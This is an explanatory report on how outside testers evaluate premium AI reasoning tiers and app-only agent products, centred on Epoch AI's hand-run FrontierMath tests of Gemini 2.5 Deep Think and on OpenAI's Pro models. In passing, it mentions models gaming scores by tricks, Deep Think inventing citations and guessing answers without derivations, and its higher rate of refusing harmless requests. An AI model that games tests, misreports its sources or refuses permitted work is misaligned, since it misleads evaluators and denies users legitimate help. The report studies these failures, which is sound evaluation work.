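# Premium AI reasoning tiers and agent products that outside testers cannot run through an API

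## What outside testers run and what subscribers use

Developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, sell access to them in two ways. Subscribers use a website or phone app, while software companies connect their own programs to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets programs send requests and receive answers. Since December 2024, developers have offered some of their strongest configurations to subscribers first, or to subscribers only, and have priced others well above the ordinary model.

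Most independent measurement of AI is done through the API. API-based testers are organisations outside the developer that run scripted tests on models through it. They usually test the standard API model, which is the ordinary version that any developer account can call at list price. Two kinds of product are harder for them to reach. A premium reasoning tier, such as Google's Deep Think or OpenAI's Pro models, is a higher-priced setting that uses much more computation on each answer. An agent product is a finished application in which a model uses tools over many steps, such as OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, or its programming assistant Codex. A product is app-only if people can use it in a web or phone application but not through a public API. Each product has to be examined separately to establish how much stronger it is than the standard API model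 and how anyone outside the developer could tell.

### How a scripted test works

An API-based test needs a fixed set of tasks, software that lets the model act on them, repeated runs, and scoring that does not require a person to read everything. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, describes one such procedure in detail. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that it predicts a model will complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt most of them, averages the times of the successful attempts, and fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the human duration. The time horizon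 for OpenAI's GPT-5 is about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

A model by itself only produces text, so the tester has to add a scaffold (some sources call it a harness), which is software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs its loop of actions. METR first tries the model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. This is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. METR then launches six independent runs on every task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Each run continues over many steps until the model finishes, runs out of time or uses up its token budget, the maximum number of tokens (short pieces of words) it may read and write.

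METR chose tasks with clear success criteria, so programs can score the results. Software and staff then look for runs in which the model got its score by a trick, and several people review the suspicious ones. METR also checks whether the token budget was large enough. In theory the runs take about a day, but with breakdowns and restarts the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

### Four obstacles

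The most obvious obstacle is a missing endpoint, the address to which a program sends its requests. Without one, a scaffold cannot connect to the model, and the tester must type tasks into the app, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. A company can add API access later. OpenAI's API guide now lists a pro mode for GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the GPT-6 Pro option in ChatGPT, so this premium setting is not limited to the app.

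Usage caps also limit testers, even those willing to work by hand. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* lists 15 Pro messages a month for each Standard seat, so 1,000 messages would take 67 months. A Premium seat gets 50 a week and would need 20 weeks. Agent products have had caps of similar size. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* lists the monthly limits for a product, since withdrawn, that operated a web browser for the user. Maginative's *ChatGPT's Deep Research Now Available to Plus, Team, and Enterprise Users* reported the Deep Research limits of early 2025; OpenAI's current help page gives no figures.

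| Product and plan | Cap | Time for 1,000 requests on one subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Pro messages, Business Standard | 15 a month | 67 months |
| Pro messages, Business Premium | 50 a week | 20 weeks |
| ChatGPT agent, Plus | 40 a month | 25 months |
| ChatGPT agent, Pro | 400 a month | 2.5 months |
| Deep Research, Plus | 10 a month | 100 months |
| Deep Research, Pro | 120 a month | a little over 8 months |

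The table probably understates the delay for Pro messages, because one chat message involves much less work than one of METR's runs, in which the model may take dozens of actions. The comparison is fairer for ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI counted only the user's initial request against the limit, not the clarifications that followed. An organisation can also shorten the delay by buying more seats. Twenty Premium seats would supply 1,000 Pro messages in a week, which is about how long METR's ordinary procedure takes. A full test is therefore possible under the caps, but it is slow for a single tester and laborious for a large one.

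Price remains an obstacle even where testers can use an API. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* sets the API price at $10 per million tokens that the model reads and $50 per million that it writes. OpenAI's rate card for ChatGPT lists the same prices for GPT-6 Pro, and $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, the model that handles ordinary requests there. If each of 1,000 runs writes 200,000 tokens, the output costs $2,000 at the Sol rate and $10,000 at the Astra rate. Pro mode costs more because it writes more tokens. OpenRouter, which resells access to many developers' models, says a typical pro request costs several times as much as the same request to GPT-6 Astra. If it cost four times as much, the test would cost $40,000 before any charge for input. OpenAI halves its prices for work sent in batches, but batches suit single questions better than long runs in which every step depends on the one before. A $40,000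 test is a small expense for a developer but a large one for a university group that wants to compare ten models.

The last obstacle is contractual. A tester could write a script that operates the app as a person would, turning a subscription into a makeshift API. But OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbids users to "Automatically or programmatically extract data or Output", where output means whatever the service returns, or to circumvent rate limits. OpenAI's API falls under separate business terms. A company subscription to ChatGPT doesn't avoid the ban on programmatic extraction, because OpenAI repeats it for Business users.

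Google (2026) has a narrower rule in its American terms, which bar automated access only when it is "in violation of the machine-readable instructions on our web pages". These instructions include, for instance, a robots.txt file, which lists the addresses on a site that automated visitors should leave alone. Whether a script may use a given Google product depends on what that file contains. Another clause affects safety work more. Google prohibits jailbreaking and adversarial prompting, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, except within its own safety and bug testing programmes, so a tester needs Google's agreement before checking what the Gemini app would do for a determined wrongdoer.

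Apps are also a problem for testers who need to keep their tasks secret. If test questions leak into training data, later models may do well on them because they saw them in training. When METR runs an open model on its private tasks, it requires a provider that retains no data. OpenAI, by contrast, may use what ChatGPT subscribers type to improve its services unless they opt out. It also kept ChatGPT agent conversations until the user deleted them, and for up to 90 days afterwards.

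### Why a product may do better than the standard model

A subscriber's product may outperform the standard API model because it uses more test-time compute, has differently trained weights, or has better tools or a better scaffold. An outsider can imitate only some of these advantages.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to the computation used to train it. GPT-6 Astra Pro is a clean case: OpenRouter describes it as the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra, set to spend far more tokens on reasoning. How much such spending can buy is the subject of Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. It offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, that is, factors of ten:

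effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, and inference here means test-time compute. By this rule, a 100-fold increase in test-time compute (two orders of magnitude) is equivalent to about a 25-fold increase in pre-training compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). Forethought warns against relying on the formula in its essay. The gains are greatest on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and many techniques stop improving results after a certain amount of compute. Still, a tester who can call the standard model can get much of this advantage by allowing longer reasoning or more attempts.

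Deep Research ran on an early version of OpenAI's o3 model optimised for web browsing, Maginative reported. If a developer trains a model specially for a product and does not offer that model through the API, outside testers cannot reproduce the product exactly. They can give the standard model a browser and a large budget, but it lacks the special training, and they cannot know how much that training contributed.

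Tools and scaffolds are easier to copy, at least in principle. ChatGPT agent took screenshots, clicked buttons and filled in forms in a virtual browser, and it could use apps the user had connected. A model without a browser would fail at many of the same tasks, however capable it was. Testers can build their own scaffolds and can sometimes use the developer's. The scaffolds METR may choose from include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and METR has compared both with its own.

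Products tend to combine these advantages. Deep Research had special training, web tools and long working times, so a gap between its score and the standard model's would not be enough on its own to determine which of them caused it.

### Many attempts and one answer

One way of spending test-time compute deserves a closer look. Parallel test-time compute means running several lines of reasoning at once and combining them or choosing among them. Take a problem that a model solves in 20% of attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 0.8, so eight independent attempts all fail with probability 0.8⁸, about 0.17. The chance that at least one succeeds is

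1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83

or 83%. Researchers call the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts pass@k; here pass@8 is 83% where pass@1 is 20%.

The user, however, wants one answer, and the system must choose it from eight candidates, of which on average fewer than two are right. A random choice brings the success rate back to 20%. If a program can verify solutions, as a proof checker or a good set of software tests can, the system keeps the full 83%. Voting falls between the two if wrong answers never agree with one another. The right answer then wins whenever at least two attempts reach it, which happens in about 50% of cases, and a random choice when all eight answers differ adds about 4 percentage points. If the model often repeats the same mistake, voting can do worse than a single attempt. The method of choosing, called the selector, is therefore a large part of what a developer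 sells in a parallel system, and a tester with access only to the standard model has to build one.

Assuming that attempts are independent also overstates how much repeated attempts help. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its average was near 50%. Six independent attempts at 50% each would produce at least one success 98% of the time, but in METR's data GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about two thirds of the tasks. Repeating the tasks it always failed did not help, although it might have solved some of them with a different scaffold or longer reasoning.

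### What METR has not measured, and what a safe result covers

METR tells readers not to treat its published results as "a complete record of the most capable models". It has limited capacity, prioritizes evaluations relevant to the risks of AI acting autonomously, and publishes only when a model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. It lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, xAI's Grok 4.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. The list is undated, but the last update logged beside it is from May 8, 2026.

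None of the three is a premium tier, so gaps arise even where access is simple. The gaps are larger for premium tiers. Between March 2025 and May 2026, METR logged additions from most leading developers, but no Deep Think or OpenAI Pro models. (Gemini 3 Pro does appear, but it is Google's ordinary model despite the name.) Even with access, METR might struggle to tell the newest systems apart if they exceed 16 hours, because it considers measurements above that length unreliable with its present tasks.

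An unmeasured product is a nuisance for most buyers, but it is a more serious problem when the test concerns dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks. If the standard model completes a dangerous task, a product that adds computation and tools to the same model very likely can too, unless its safeguards intervene. But a failure by the standard model applies only to the weights, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts tested. If an evaluator flags models as dangerous once they succeed half the time, the model in the example above, at 20%, is judged safe. With eight attempts and a reliable checker, the same model succeeds 83% of the time, and computer intrusion may not require a separate checker, since the attacker can see whether the attack worked.

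Forethought's essay argues that laws that single out models by the amount of computation used in training treat danger as a property of the model. Once test-time compute raises ability, danger also depends on how somebody uses the model, which is much harder to write into a threshold. Outsiders who cannot run the strongest configuration must rely largely on the developer's system card, a published report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests (Google calls its shorter version a model card). It therefore matters a good deal whether the card covers the product or only the underlying model.

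A more capable product is not necessarily more dangerous in users' hands. OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent included requests for confirmation before consequential actions, refusals of forbidden tasks, monitoring for malicious instructions and a list of blocked websites. The monthly cap also limited misusers as much as testers. Someone who builds a strong scaffold around the standard API model has no such cap, and may be able to build something close to the product with fewer restrictions.

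## Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, tested by hand

On 1 August 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to subscribers of Google AI Ultra, its top consumer plan. The product had no public API, so anyone outside Google who wanted to know how far it surpassed Gemini 2.5 Pro, the family's standard API model, had to type questions into the Gemini app. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and runs its own benchmarks, typed in 350 mathematics problems and described the work in detail in *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*.

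Ultra cost $249.99 a month in the United States, and 9to5Google reported that subscribers would get "a few prompts" per day. Google has since specified a limit of up to 10 prompts a day for a later version, Deep Think 3.1. At that rate, one subscriber would need 35 days to ask 350 questions once each.

Google calls Deep Think's technique parallel thinking. According to Google's launch post, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the model generates many ideas at once, considers them side by side, and may revise or combine them before answering. This is parallel test-time compute in which the system also selects the answer. Google does not say in the post how many lines of reasoning the model runs or how it chooses among them.

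Extra computation was only part of the difference. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) also describes further reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, on problem-solving and theorem-proving data. Google gave the model a curated collection of solved mathematics problems too. In the app, Deep Think could run code and search the web without being asked.

### The gold-medal model that subscribers did not get

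Eleven days before the release, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that an advanced version of Deep Think had solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. It did so within the 4.5-hour limit and earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Google had added general hints about IMO problems to the model's instructions. The organisers confirmed that the answers were complete and correct, but they did not examine the model or how Google had run it.

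Subscribers received what Google called a variation of that model, faster and more practical for daily use. In Google's internal tests, the subscriber version scored 60.7% on the same olympiad, or about 25 points, a bronze-medal score. Google gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians and academics. The two versions were easy to confuse, and Google's Logan Kilpatrick first announced the app's model as the one that had won gold (Willison, 2025), then posted a correction.

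The olympiad is weak evidence about the gap between Deep Think and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five of that year's problems were easy or medium by IMO standards and the sixth was extremely hard, which left little room for a better model to score higher. MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics competitions, had already tried a simple form of parallel computation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and judged them against one another in a knockout bracket. It scored 31.6%, about half of what Deep Think scored in a single attempt. A professor at UCLA claimed to have reached the full gold-medal score with only Gemini 2.5 Pro and a scaffold, though Epoch AI noted that nobody had independently verified this. If he was right, a tester with API access could have beaten the product that subscribers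 were paying for.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI used its own benchmark, FrontierMath, which then had 350 original problems by expert mathematicians. Tiers 1–3 hold 300 problems, ranging from advanced undergraduate level to early-career research, and Tier 4 holds 50 exceptionally hard research-level problems. Each problem has a short final answer, typically an integer or a symbolic expression, so a program can check it and a lucky guess is unlikely. Epoch AI has published only 12 problems and computes its scores on the other 338. When it first tested six leading models, including o1-preview and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each solved less than 2%.

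OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the statements and solutions for most of its problems. Google had only the public samples, so OpenAI's access could not have helped Deep Think. Epoch AI had found no statistically significant difference between OpenAI models' results on the problems OpenAI has and their results on the rest.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update corrected errors in 135 problems and removed 12 others, together 42% of the set. All scores from 2025 therefore come from a partly faulty exam. Both Gemini models faced the same faults, so the comparison between them should be less distorted than either score alone.

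### Four people, 350 problems

Google commissioned the evaluation, but Epoch AI says it kept editorial control. Some of the published findings are unfavorable to Google, including that the model repeatedly invented citations.

Epoch AI's grading software requires each answer as a short Python function, so the evaluators first had to write a prompt that made Deep Think produce one. They tried versions on the public problems until they found one that reliably gave the right format and with which Deep Think did no worse than when given the problem alone.

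Four employees then entered all 350 problems into the app over several days, one message per problem. They recorded each full response and saved the code in a separate file. Unlike a script, which specifies the model in its code, the app required the user to select Gemini 2.5 Pro and then press a Deep Think button, so a slip could have sent a question to the ordinary model. The employees therefore took a screenshot each time to show that Deep Think was on, and another evaluator checked the screenshots. To protect the secret problems, the evaluators set the app not to store conversations or use them for training.

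Deep Think sometimes returned nothing, so the evaluators tried again, up to ten times, and kept the first response whether or not it was correct. The score therefore still reflects one answer per problem. Nine problems never got a response. If all nine were in Tiers 1–3, they could have lowered the score for those tiers by at most 3 percentage points. In Tier 4, where only 48 problems count, each missing answer could have lowered the score by 2 points.

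The grading also needed repairs by hand:

| What went wrong | Problems affected | Correct answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No Python function in the response | 10 | 4 |
| Two copies of the function, which did not paste as valid code | 6 | 2 |
| Answer in the wrong mathematical type | 2 | 2 |
| Function had the wrong name | 1 | 1 |

Epoch AI counted the nine recovered answers as correct because it had imposed the Python format for its own convenience and a person reading the chat would have accepted them. Eight of them raised the Tiers 1–3 score by 3 points, and the ninth raised the Tier 4 score by 2.

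Deep Think's final scores were 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 10% on Tier 4, both records at the time. Without the repairs, they would have been about 26% and 8%. It solved about half the problems in the easiest tier and fewer as the tiers got harder. On Tier 4, it solved five of 48 problems. In July 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) had reported a best Tier 4 score of 6.3%, or three problems, by OpenAI's o4-mini. A lead of two problems is weak evidence that Deep Think is better at Tier 4 problems.

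### How far ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that the standard model, the June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 10% on Tiers 1–3 when tested through the API, with a standard error of 2 points. Deep Think's score was almost three times as high, and chance can't explain a 19-point difference on 290 problems.

API errors can't explain it either. Epoch AI encountered an unusual number of errors with Gemini 2.5 Pro and marked 21 problems as wrong because no run finished, even after at least ten retries each. If the model had solved all 21, it would have scored 17%.

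The two tests differed, however. In Epoch AI's scripted tests, a model can write Python code, read the result and try again before submitting an answer through a special tool. Deep Think had one conversational turn, though it could run code internally before replying. It also had built-in web search, which Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have when run through the API. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to submit its answer in the required form, while Deep Think got credit for any right answer in the chat. Search and lenient grading favoured Deep Think, but the single turn may have held it back.

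The grading accounts for 3 of the 19 points. The effect of search is harder to estimate. Epoch AI allows search on FrontierMath because the problems are unpublished, but some of them depend on obscure results that a search might find. Deep Think did not always search. Epoch AI also tried an older olympiad problem containing "aquaesulian", a word coined for that problem. A search would have found the solution, but Deep Think got the problem wrong.

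Other evidence is mixed on how much the testing method matters. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in a hand-run test in the app and six in a scripted test through the API, although not all the same ones. This supports testing by hand, but it covers only one model on 48 problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a case from early 2025 in which OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved 32% of FrontierMath, whereas Epoch AI got 11% with its own scaffold. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more test-time compute or a different subset of problems. The ratio between those two scores is about the same as the ratio between Deep Think's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's, even though both o3-mini scores came from the same model.

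Google's own comparisons make it unlikely that the whole gap came from the set-up. Google took its Gemini scores from the app and compared models without additional tools, so search should not have affected them:

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 21.6% | 34.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (competitive programming) | 74.2% | 87.6% |
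| AIME 2025 (American school mathematics competition) | 88.0% | 99.2% |

These are the developer's figures for its own product, but they agree in direction with Epoch AI's result. Together, the tests make it very likely that Deep Think was substantially better at mathematics than the standard model. They don't show that it was three times as good, because part of that ratio came from the tools and the grading.

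Testers could also get nearly all of Deep Think's results without subscribing to it. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5, called through the API, matched Deep Think's 29% on Tiers 1–3 when given ten times the usual token budget. In Epoch AI's collection of runs, Deep Think solved only two problems that no other model had solved.

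Epoch AI wrote that one of the five Tier 4 problems Deep Think solved had not been solved by any other developer's model. The problem's author, Jonathan Novak, said that Deep Think had followed the approach he had in mind. Epoch AI later added a note that the initial run of Gemini 2.5 Pro had also solved the problem and nobody had noticed. The original claim is still true because it was about other developers' models, but the problem is no evidence that Deep Think could do something the standard model could not.

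### What people noticed by reading the answers

Testing by hand gives the tester little control. Epoch AI could not set a token budget, switch off the tools or inspect the separate lines of reasoning, and it got only one answer to each FrontierMath problem. It has since used this method even for a model with an API. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a run of GPT-5.2 Pro on the ChatGPT website after timeouts spoiled the scripted test.

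People who read whole answers can catch errors that an automatic check of the final answer will miss. Epoch AI gave Deep Think two problems from the 2024 olympiad, ten times each, and it never produced a valid proof. The easier problem was to find how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a board with hidden monsters. The answer is 3. Deep Think gave that answer four times out of ten, so an automatic check would have scored it 40%, but its reasoning was completely wrong all four times.

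FrontierMath's answers are harder to guess, but shortcuts are possible there too. On a variant of one public problem, Deep Think sometimes worked out small cases, guessed the formula from the pattern and got the right answer without a derivation. Epoch AI designs the real problems to resist this strategy but concedes that models can be good at it. Some unknown part of the 29% may therefore come from right answers reached without sound mathematics.

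Epoch AI also commissioned two professional mathematicians to use the product. Paata Ivanisvili tried it on eight problems from his own research, and in six cases it cited work that did not exist or did not contain the claimed result. Dan Romik had fewer problems with citations. Deep Think found a logical error in his graduate textbook but also reported many that did not exist. Both mathematicians considered it a helpful research assistant, about as good as the best models then available. This is a much smaller advantage than the benchmark suggests, although two people's impressions aren't enough to be sure.

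On at least one very simple problem, Deep Think had no advantage over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The problem asks how many trucks are needed to carry 80 flagstones of 75 pounds each if a truck can carry 2,000 pounds. The answer is four, because each truck can take only 26 whole stones, so three trucks carry 78. Dividing the total weight of 6,000 pounds by 2,000 gives three because it ignores this limit, which both models missed.

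### Google's tests for dangerous capabilities

Epoch AI tested only mathematics. The main public source on dangerous capabilities is Google's model card, which applies the company's Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Google also sets an alert threshold below each level to get some warning before a model reaches it.

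Google ran the full set of tests on Deep Think because of what it called "exceptional differences" from earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro models. Its most serious conclusion was that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in some scenarios to reach the alert threshold. A model reaches the critical level above that if it could substantially increase the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties. Google said it needed further study to decide whether Deep Think had reached the critical level, and it released the product with added safeguards in the meantime.

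This judgement rested partly on multiple-choice tests, in which Deep Think beat the best earlier Gemini model on every biology and chemistry benchmark that Google reported. Google gave more weight to a panel of eight internal and seven external experts, who worked through what an attacker with few resources would need. The experts estimated that the model helped substantially more than web searches with some parts of the process. On a separate set of open-ended questions, Deep Think's answers were often more detailed than those of earlier models, and some were potentially usable, but they did not consistently get past all the key obstacles.

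Google also compares Deep Think with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the other areas, where the differences are smaller. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Deep Think did better, but solved only 3 of 13 hard challenges in one set and 4 of 12 in another. The two models performed about equally on machine learning research tasks. Google presents only the weapons warning as new with Deep Think, which implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not triggered it.

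The difference in cybersecurity may be small partly because of how Google scored those tests. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once, and on the second set both models had dozens of attempts, so the standard model already got much of the benefit of parallel computation. A plan for a biological weapon is harder to check than a computer intrusion, so a product that is better at choosing among its own ideas may have more of an advantage in biology.

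A scripted study of Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore probably have given an outside tester a fair picture of Deep Think's abilities in machine learning research and a roughly fair one in cybersecurity, but it could have missed the increase in weapons knowledge. Testing the app by hand would not have solved the problem, because subscribers always had the new safeguards switched on, while Google measured capabilities without them. Deep Think also refused harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A refusal in the app would have shown that a safeguard worked, but not whether the model could have answered. Google also said its rate limits helped make harmful information harder to extract.

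Google's risk evaluations also used a different version of Deep Think from the one it sold. This preliminary version had a slightly different thinking prompt and different settings for long answers. Google did not believe these differences meaningfully affected its assessment.

Google says it gave a small set of outside specialist organisations access to Deep Think to test for these risks, using methods they chose themselves. Their interim results on weapons were mixed. The model planned better and sometimes gave specific, usable technical help, but it also made mistakes that only an expert would spot. In cybersecurity they found it similar to earlier models, and their work on deceptive behaviour was still under way when Google published the card. Google does not name the groups and only summarises their findings, so readers cannot tell how many questions the groups asked or how hard they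 pushed the model.

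## OpenAI's Pro models and Grok 4 Heavy

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pro, a premium plan costing $200 a month, in December 2024, eight months before Google opened Deep Think to subscribers. The plan included o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more computation on each answer. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is no longer the most expensive AI model*, o1-pro was available only through ChatGPT until OpenAI added it to the API in March 2025.

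OpenAI has since released Pro versions of most of its leading models. These show the effect of extra computation more clearly than Deep Think does. Deep Think also had its own training and a built-in web search, so its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro has several possible causes. OpenAI has repeatedly described a Pro model as the ordinary model run with more compute. If that is right, any difference in scores between the two comes from the extra test-time compute and how the final answer is chosen.

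### The price of testing o1-pro

OpenAI charged developers $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens for o1-pro. Crouse's *Have Some Spare Cash?* (2025) lists the prices for o1 as $15 and $60. OpenAI said o1-pro used more compute than o1 "to provide consistently better responses". Neowin's *OpenAI's o1 Pro now available to developers* adds that requests sent in batches cost half as much.

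The cost of running a test depends on these prices and the number of tokens the model uses. In December 2024 ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI models, ran an early version of OpenAI's o3 on 100 visual puzzles, each of which requires the solver to infer a rule from a few worked examples. With six attempts at every puzzle, o3 used 33.5 million tokens, or about 56,000 per attempt, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). If another model used the same number, and nearly all of them were output, the run would cost about 33.5 times that model's price per million output tokens.

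OpenAI lowered its prices in June 2025, when it replaced o1-pro with o3-pro. The new model cost $20 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens, and OpenAI cut the price of o3 to $2 and $8 at the same time, according to *OpenAI debuts o3-pro, an updated reasoning model*. The Pro model still cost ten times as much as the ordinary one.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the 100-puzzle run |
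|---|---|---|
| o1 | $60 | $2,010 |
| o1-pro | $600 | $20,100 |
| o1-pro, in batches | $300 | $10,050 |
| o3, from June 2025 | $8 | $268 |
| o3-pro | $80 | $2,680 |

These figures are rough because o1-pro might have used more or fewer tokens than o3 did, but they agree with a contemporary estimate. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* applied o1-pro's prices to the same o3 test and got about $200 per puzzle.

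ARC Prize's public *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. At $20,100, o1-pro was over that limit, and it would have slightly exceeded it even at the batch price. With one attempt per puzzle instead of six, the run would have cost about $3,350, so a tester with a moderate budget could have measured o1-pro, but not with as many attempts as ARC Prize gave o3.

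ARC Prize estimated that o1-pro scored 1% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of puzzles it released in March 2025, compared with 4% for o3 at a low compute setting, 0.3% for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and 0% for GPT-4.5. ARC Prize notes on its leaderboard that it estimated at least one ARC-AGI-2 score from partial testing. Scores this close to zero can't show whether o1-pro's higher price bought better performance, because a model could be much better than o1 at most tasks and still fail nearly every puzzle in a set this hard.

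Apart from its cost, o1-pro was inconvenient to test because it was the first OpenAI model to work only through the company's new Responses API (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI platform*). Testers whose software used the older interface had to change it first. The model also could not stream its answer piece by piece as it wrote, so the software had to wait for the whole response.

### From separate models to an API setting

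The wait for API access has shortened since o1-pro, though not steadily. OpenAI launched o3-pro in ChatGPT and the API together, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3-pro may be too smart for small talk*. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI went back to releasing the Pro model in ChatGPT first. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), developers could call the ordinary reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and two smaller versions of it, while gpt-5-thinking-pro, which subscribers knew as GPT-5 Pro, was an option in ChatGPT. GPT-5 Pro reached the API in October. The delay for GPT-5.5 Pro was one day. OpenAI published its system card on 23 April 2026 and announced API access on 24 April in an update to *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

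Pro stopped being a separate model in the API with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to keep their chosen model and set its reasoning mode to "pro", a setting GPT-6 also supports. A tester can therefore run a controlled comparison by changing one line of a script. Developers set reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, separately from the mode. If they leave it out, GPT-5.6 uses medium effort in both modes, so a tester who only turns on pro mode will not see the most the product can do.

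OpenAI has also changed how it charges for pro models. o1-pro and o3-pro cost ten times as much per token as their ordinary versions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, as for GPT-6 Astra, the extra cost of pro mode comes from using more reasoning tokens, according to OpenRouter's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pro*. This makes bills harder to predict but gives testers some idea of how much more work the model did.

Testing by hand in the app has become more error-prone. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, subscribers on the $200 plan have a weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, and ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort once they reach it. An evaluator entering hundreds of problems who missed the switch would record the weaker model's answers as GPT-6 Pro's. On the $100 plan, GPT-6 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro share one weekly allowance, so an evaluator cannot double the number of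 questions by alternating between them.

Moving ChatGPT's slider from Extra High to Pro changes both the amount of computation and the model, from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. To isolate the effect of pro mode, a tester has to compare GPT-6 Astra with and without it through the API.

Both Pro options that OpenAI now lists for ChatGPT, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and GPT-6 Pro, have a counterpart in the API. It is less clear whether xAI offers API access to its premium tier, Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of Grok 4 on a question at the same time. Grok 4 Heavy had no API when Epoch AI tested it in October 2025, and there is no firm evidence from after that date.

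### Three premium tiers on FrontierMath Tier 4

In October, Epoch AI tested Grok 4 Heavy, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on the same 48 research-level problems. None of the three had an API when the work began, so the evaluators used a simple prompt in the web apps and graded the answers by hand. All three products could search the web and run code, so comparing them avoids much of the mismatch that complicates comparing Deep Think with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was run by script.

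GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems (13%), and Deep Think solved five. Epoch AI did not consider this difference statistically significant. With so few problems, GPT-5 Pro's score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, more than twice the gap between the two. Epoch AI described Grok 4 Heavy as lagging behind.

OpenAI made GPT-5 Pro available through its API before Epoch AI published the comparison, so Epoch AI could run the model again on its usual scaffold. GPT-5 Pro again solved six problems, but the two runs together covered eight different problems, or 17%. It must therefore have solved four problems both times, two only in the app and two only through the API. The difference between the problems solved in the two runs was larger than GPT-5 Pro's lead over Deep Think. Luck was still a minor part of the result, because if GPT-5 Pro had the same one-in-eight chance of solving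 every problem, the two runs would have shared fewer than one solved problem on average. It could solve a few of the problems fairly reliably and had a small chance of solving some others.

OpenAI's access to part of the test does not seem to have raised GPT-5 Pro's score. OpenAI had the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved three of the 28 and five of the 20. If OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it had, one would expect a higher success rate on those 28.

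Earlier models had together solved eight Tier 4 problems. Across their runs, the three premium products solved those eight and one more, which GPT-5 Pro solved both times. No product solved more than six in a single run. The comparison was between premium products, so it does not show how far GPT-5 Pro was ahead of ordinary GPT-5.

### How far Pro is ahead of the ordinary model

Results for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, bear on that question more directly. Epoch AI had access to the model before release. According to its statement in the newsletter post *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath and 38% on Tier 4, or about 18 problems. The ordinary model also reached 38% on Tier 4 when testers set it to extra-high effort and counted every problem it solved at least once in ten attempts. The post notes that these included one problem no model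 had solved before.

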